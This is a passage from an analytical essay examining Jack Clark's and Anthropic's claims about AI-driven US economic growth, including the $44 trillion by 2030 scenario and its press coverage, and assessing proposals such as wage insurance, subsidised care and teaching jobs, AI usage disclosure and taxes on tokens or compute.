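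The extreme scenario is a much more serious challenge to Clark's reasoning. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, so their economy reaches 15 percent growth without the breakthrough in physical production that Clark said would prove him wrong. This is possible because a large part of the economy is open to AI. Management, professional, sales and office jobs make up 62 percent of US employment, and they exist in hospitals and construction firms as well as in software companies. Clark's main reason for expecting moderate growth fails if AI spreads through all that work quickly, but his range looks much more sensible if each industry delays it as Kaiser Permanente did.

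### The $44 trillion speech

On October 17, 2026, Clark told officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. He conceded that this "sounds very outlandish" but said it is "implicated by the technology continuing to get better", according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026).

That condition is far too weak, because the technology also keeps getting better in the modest scenario, where GDP is $34.1 trillion. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Clark did not say that the $44 trillion figure came from the most extreme of three scenarios, or that nearly 12 percent of workers are unemployed in it. He had been more careful in September. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), he discussed what governments could do "if you end up with this level of GDP growth",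 and NPR made clear that this was the extreme case.

Much of the press coverage of Bangkok made the $44 trillion figure more misleading. Reuters attributed it to one of Anthropic's "internal economic models", which makes it sound like a central forecast. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported that output could "nearly double", but a rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47 percent. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) said the forecast was conditional, but its headline credited AI with the entire rise of nearly 50 percent. The economy would also grow without AI, and Korinek and colleagues put AI's own contribution at 32 percent. The exception was EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026), whose headline correctly called the scenario extreme.

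Clark's explanation of the number is also hard to reconcile with the model. He pointed to faster scientific discovery and said growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. But faster research contributes very little in the extreme scenario, where the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Most of the extra output comes from automating office work that people already do, and AI creates no new tasks for them.

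Clark has a partial defense. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Korinek and colleagues include the benefits of that in their productivity assumption, so the assumption implicitly includes some scientific progress. Still, an official who left the hall thinking the $44 trillion comes from new industries full of new jobs would have been mistaken.

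Clark has attached no probability to the figure, so it also should not be read as his new forecast. Korinek and colleagues have not attached one either, and they say their scenarios "are not predictions".

### What the reviewers objected to

Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, and Anthropic published a summary of their criticisms without saying who made each one. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

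More than one reviewer argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues agree that their figure for research is probably a lower bound. In their model, research budgets are a fixed share of GDP in any given year, so a richer economy spends more on research. But new ideas get harder to find, and the benefits take decades to build up. They also assume that new discoveries don't make AI better at automating work. If that is wrong, and AI research produces AI that speeds up further research, growth could be considerably faster.

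Other omissions make the model understate the harm. It doesn't follow individual workers, and in it a clerk who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. It also leaves out the damage to other businesses when people who lose their jobs cut their spending. That is an odd omission in a scenario with 12 percent unemployment, since falling demand is a large part of what makes ordinary recessions painful. Falling demand could reduce GDP as well as employment, so the extreme scenario's projection of GDP growth may be less reliable than its projection of unemployment.

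### Other forecasts, and the economy so far

Most outside forecasts are well below $44 trillion. Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's near their modest scenario. They compare their substantial scenario with 2023 forecasts by McKinsey and by Goldman Sachs economists, who expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. For the extreme scenario, they had to turn to studies of artificial general intelligence and narratives such as *AI 2027*.

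In February 2026, the IMF said in *A Global Vision for Indian AI* that AI could add up to 0.8 of a percentage point to annual global growth. According to 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, the Congressional Budget Office was projecting long-run US growth of 1.7 percent, and the most optimistic forecast at the Federal Reserve was about 2.4 percent. Clark's bear case is higher than both US forecasts.

The public's expectations are closer to Clark's. Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and fed their expectations about AI into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent by 2030, though the middle half ranged from 3 to 10 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents were more cautious, with about 80 percent of each group surveyed saying the world would have changed little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion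 by 2030* (2026). The institute didn't ask those groups about GDP, but its analysts noted that electrification and the personal computer took decades to affect measured productivity.

So far, the economic data look more like the lower forecasts. NPR reported in September that growth in the extreme scenario was more than seven times its current pace, which implies that the economy was then growing at a little over 2 percent a year. McCrory described labor productivity growth in June as "modestly strong" in the Odd Lots interview published by The Transcript Desk. He saw suggestive signs that it was stronger in industries that had adopted AI, but total factor productivity suggested the opposite. At Harvard in September, he attributed the lack of a surge to the cost of reorganizing a company around AI, which firms have to pay before they see the benefits, 赵 reported.

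This doesn't rule out the extreme scenario, because the three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving and spreading. In the meantime, GDP alone could be misleading, because building data centers adds to it even if AI has not yet made anyone more productive. The model leaves that boost out. Output per hour should be a better guide, although McCrory said that getting a real-time signal on productivity "might be the hardest thing to do".

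## What Clark asks governments to do

Clark first asks governments for better data on how people use AI, which would help with the measurement problems that he and McCrory keep encountering. His other ideas cost much more. He wants governments to use AI-driven growth to create good jobs in fields like teaching and nursing, to support people who lose work, and to tax AI companies if they become rich enough. He has mostly sketched these ideas in interviews, without giving tax rates or budgets. He offered Klein several ideas in February 2026, after saying that "we don't have clear policy ideas".

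### Data from every AI company

When Cowen asked on Conversations with Tyler in March 2025 how liability law should change, Clark said he had thought more about what AI companies should disclose. He also suggested extending the Economic Index to all AI firms and linking it to data governments gather.

The Index covers only Claude, so if a bank moved 5,000 analysts to ChatGPT, the Index would show less financial analysis even though the analysts were using as much AI as before. If every AI company reported its usage, the combined data would show no drop. Government statisticians could then compare AI use with payroll records and check whether hiring had fallen in the occupations and regions where use had risen. This would require all the companies to classify tasks the same way.

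Cowen doubted that information changes much. People know a lot about global warming, he said, but most still eat meat. Clark replied that measuring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had helped redirect large amounts of capital. He is mainly trying to reach officials. He told Klein that politicians respond to what happens to their constituents, and that Anthropic can now show someone from Indiana how people there use AI and how that relates to the state's main sources of employment.

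By June 2026 Clark was saying on Odd Lots that the law should eventually require disclosure. He also wants governments to employ people who can interpret the data. In a 2026 interview with Channel 4 News, he said that 20 people working on how powerful AI might change society would prepare Britain better than almost anything else, according to a machine transcript, FindTube's *Anthropic's Jack Clark on the jobs crisis the politicians aren't ready for*. Hiring such people is by far the cheapest of his proposals, and it makes sense even if AI never causes mass unemployment.

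### More teachers and nurses

Clark expects people will still want humans to do certain jobs, however good robots become. He told Channel 4 News that he would send his toddler to a nursery with ten people and one robot rather than one with ten robots and one person. His mother was a nurse, and he thinks society underpays this kind of work. He told Thompson that if AI made the economy boom, governments could create more jobs in teaching and nursing and raise the pay through "cross-sector wage subsidies".

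Suppose a care home can afford to pay $35,000 a year, but too few people want the job at that wage. The government taxes industries that AI has made richer and gives the care home $10,000 per worker. It can now offer $45,000 and fill its vacancies. The government already pays the wages in state schools, so it could hire more teachers and pay them more.

This assumes that people who lose office jobs can and will do the new ones. Klein doubted that the economy could quickly turn marketing graduates into nurses. Higher pay would probably have more effect on what the next group of students chooses to study. There may be time for that if employment changes as slowly as Clark expects, but there would be much less on Amodei's five-year timetable.

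### Time to find another job

Clark suggested to Klein that governments extend unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs sooner, especially in the hardest-hit occupations, and consider apprenticeships for them. Klein found this answer depressing. He said that people don't want to live on benefits and that retraining programs did badly when manufacturing jobs moved abroad.

Clark replied, without defending retraining, that time helps people more than almost anything else, because those who can't afford to search take worse-paid jobs and fall down the career ladder. The Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June offers good support for this. It cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending.

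Clark also told Channel 4 News that Anthropic advocates "wage insurance pilots". Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and then accept a worse-paid one. If it covered half the difference, someone who went from $80,000 to $50,000 would get $15,000 a year for a limited period. US evidence suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less in benefits and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so Clark is right to ask for pilots first.

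Both measures do little for new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure and usually can't claim unemployment insurance. This is a serious gap because the best evidence of harm so far concerns young people whom companies never hired. Anthropic proposes payments for people who can't find a first job after a documented search, but only once national unemployment reaches about 10 percent.

### What he has said about taxes

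When Klein asked for policies, Clark talked about growth paying for them and didn't mention a tax on AI. But he told Channel 4 News that if AI companies were "making a ton of money" while jobs disappeared, it would be sensible to tax them "appropriately". He added that governments "may" want to tax compute, the processing power AI runs on, much as they have special taxes for oil.

The interviewer asked whether a few companies could pay for all this worldwide, when supporting jobs in Britain alone might cost hundreds of billions of pounds. Clark answered that AI might raise productivity and create wealth much more widely. That would give governments more to tax, but it doesn't determine which governments get the money. A tax on data centers mainly benefits the countries that have them, and a country can lose call center jobs to AI without having many data centers.

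A tax on AI use might be easier to share among countries, because each could in principle collect it from its own users. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) described a proposal from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to study taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and produce. Korinek and Lockwood think a compute tax might work better later, if AI systems came to consume much of what the economy produces, though it would distort investment. Anthropic said such taxes deserved serious study even though they would cut its own revenue.

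According to 赵, McCrory sees a token tax partly as a way to discourage companies from adopting too much AI, and at Harvard in September compared it to taxes on carbon and tobacco. Amodei has called for wage insurance too, along with tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*.

### Jobs in "bureaucratic amber"

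A government could also use laws to stop AI from taking jobs. Cowen asked Clark how likely the US was to protect half of today's jobs with laws like those that protect lawyers and doctors. Clark saw a high chance of a political movement that tries to "freeze a load of human jobs in bureaucratic amber". He thought it would come from a wish to help people but might not help them over decades.

Cowen thought it might be the best realistic outcome. People would still have somewhere to go in the morning, AI would do the hard work, and a richer society could afford to pay them. He compared it to the welfare state, which isn't always efficient but is worth having if it persuades people to accept free trade.

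Clark objected that people need their work to mean something, and he doubted that officials could pick jobs that would provide this meaning. Cowen answered that academia already provides it, since professors take great pride in their research even though nobody reads most of it. Clark thought that many academics feel angst and know they could be doing something else. Cowen replied that even Nobel laureates can be petty and bitter, and that no future economy is likely to make people happier than Nobel laureates.

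Clark is more convincing than Cowen about the jobs themselves. An accountant who spends her days approving figures that an AI system has already checked will probably notice that she isn't needed, whereas a subsidized nurse still has patients to care for. But Cowen also made the political argument that protecting jobs may be necessary to get voters to accept AI at all. Clark didn't really answer it, though he needs to because he expects the movement to arrive.

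He did say that it would be more likely to succeed if AI companies and their customers didn't produce enough examples of good transitions. McCrory's team is exploring whether Anthropic can steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," McCrory said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

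### Anthropic's own proposals

Anthropic started by funding outside work on these questions. In June 2025, it launched the Economic Futures Program, which offered research grants of up to $50,000 and invited policy proposals for events in Washington and London (Anthropic, 2025). That fall, the company committed $10 million to expanding the program.

In October 2025 Anthropic published nine of the resulting ideas, and stressed that they weren't necessarily its own positions. They included paying employers $10,000 a year for each trainee and creating a fund of about $700 million a year for workers displaced by automation. The company said it had consistently advocated only one of the nine, faster permits for data centers and power supplies, which it needs for its business.

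Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework of June 10, 2026, is a much firmer commitment. Its recommendations for the US depend on how severe job losses are, and Clark has argued for some of them himself.

| Unemployment | Anthropic's main proposals | What Clark has backed or suggested in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Any level | Better statistics, mandatory reporting by AI companies, a government unit to track AI | Usage data from all AI firms, small expert teams |
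| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for keeping staff | Wage insurance pilots, apprenticeships |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for basic needs | Longer unemployment benefits |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, more public investment in care and teaching | Taxes on AI companies, more and better-paid jobs in teaching and nursing |

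Clark didn't mention the investment accounts, licensing reform or tax credits when Klein and Channel 4 News asked him what governments should do. The accounts are Anthropic's most prominent proposal for the mildest scenario. They would give people a financial stake in the economy, possibly including shares in AI companies, so that those who lost work to AI would own a small part of what replaced them. But $5,000 growing at 7 percent a year would reach only about $9,800 after a decade. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

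At 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to make companies displace workers more slowly. It says these must apply to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. This is closer to Cowen's position than anything Clark said in their conversation, although Anthropic wants to buy time rather than preserve the jobs forever. Anthropic is least definite about the worst case. It lists possible taxes and a universal basic income, but says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies.

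Anthropic also pledged $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The fund will pay for trials and evaluations of promising policies, so most displaced workers won't receive any of the money. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) noted that the company gave few details. Still, the evidence on wage insurance is mixed, so a good trial could be valuable.

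### Would anyone act in time?

Klein thinks politicians might well respond to a sudden collapse in employment, as they did to COVID. He worries more about slow, uneven losses like those caused by competition from China, because people can blame the victims and governments can ignore them.

Clark said on The Ezra Klein Show that better evidence could change this. If economists can use the Economic Index to make the cause of a disruption "extremely stark", he said, a proper policy discussion can follow. When Klein pressed him, he suggested the unemployment benefits and other measures described above.

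Klein then asked whether buying time would help. Benefits usually support people until a disruption ends, but AI keeps improving. Workers adapt more slowly than the technology, and governments are slower still. Someone might retrain for data center construction and then find that the demand had gone. Clark agreed that the hardest thing to explain to policymakers is that AI has no "natural stopping point". But he thought the economy would be growing so fast that governments could afford huge projects and create new kinds of jobs, if people had the will to build things.

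I don't think this fully meets the objection. When Chinese competition hit, the US already had a program for workers who lost their jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance. Officials knew the cause, but the help was too small for the damage. Better data might have made the losses harder to ignore, but it wouldn't have created the political will. Clark told Channel 4 News that changes on the scale of the New Deal require "a crisis and a political moment", though he said later in the interview that he didn't want to wait for a crisis.

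### Edwards's alternative

The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards thinks the fear of mass unemployment is overblown. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she accepted that a company might need 20 people where it once needed 200, but said most of the other 180 would find new jobs, since the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. Even the pandemic, which put about 22 million people out of work, didn't leave a class of permanently unemployed people. She also argued that the jobs exposed to AI don't employ enough people for the worst predictions to come true. That is true of jobs at technology companies, but less obviously true of office work as a whole.

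Edwards nevertheless thinks the US is badly unprepared. Unemployment insurance typically lasts 26 weeks, excludes the self-employed, and in effect requires a former employer's permission. She would replace it with a short, generous benefit that almost anyone could claim, followed by a longer one with counseling. People who still couldn't find work would get help to start a business, move, or train for jobs such as nursing and teaching.

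Much of this is compatible with Clark's proposals, but she disagrees with him about how much governments need to know before they act. She doubts that economists will ever be able to say how many jobs AI has destroyed, and companies may not know why they cut staff. In her view, governments should respond to the person who has no income, whatever the cause. They then wouldn't have to wait for Clark's stark evidence, and a graduate who had never had a job might get help too. I think this is the better way to design benefits. Clark's data would still help governments decide how much money to set aside and judge whether the jobs are likely to come back.

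Edwards also opposes targeted charges on AI companies because she expects the companies to find ways to avoid them. She would rather strengthen the corporate income tax and the estate tax, enforce antitrust law, and help workers form unions.

### Paying for it

Clark told Thompson that if AI caused massive changes in employment, it must also be growing the economy a lot. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, AI raises unemployment by about 8 percentage points, or roughly 14 million people in a workforce of 170 million. Employing all of them at a cost of $80,000 each per year would take $1.1 trillion annually, about a tenth of the extra output from AI.

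Collecting it is difficult because nearly all of that extra output goes to owners of capital, and the US taxes capital more lightly than labor. Anthropic warns that the existing tax system would therefore collect a shrinking share of the economy as the need for support rose. Clark's job subsidies depend on some version of the taxes he has only begun to describe.

AI could also destroy jobs without producing much growth. If it did the work of a $40,000 clerk for $36,000, her employer would have good reason to replace her but would save only $4,000. That is far too little to support her, let alone pay for a new job as a teacher.

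Even if strong growth comes, it may come too late. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs has already weakened without any surge in growth. Governments could borrow to cover the gap, as is standard in a recession, but Anthropic points out that the US may already have large deficits when this period begins. This is a good reason to fix unemployment insurance now and leave the larger job subsidies until there is more growth to tax.

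### What governments have done

Governments have required AI developers to disclose information, but mainly about safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Under the approach he describes, developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. These disclosures don't show which jobs AI is doing. The federal government has also created investment accounts for newborns, which Anthropic wants to extend to adults.

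It is unclear whether any government had carried out Clark's proposals on jobs by late 2026, though related ideas had reached politicians. In June, Brookings noted that some elected officials and candidates backed ideas from a list that included more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on companies' AI use and public wealth funds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed such a fund with Senator Bernie Sanders. On the day Anthropic published its framework, President Trump said he would soon meet AI executives to talk about "giving back" to the public.
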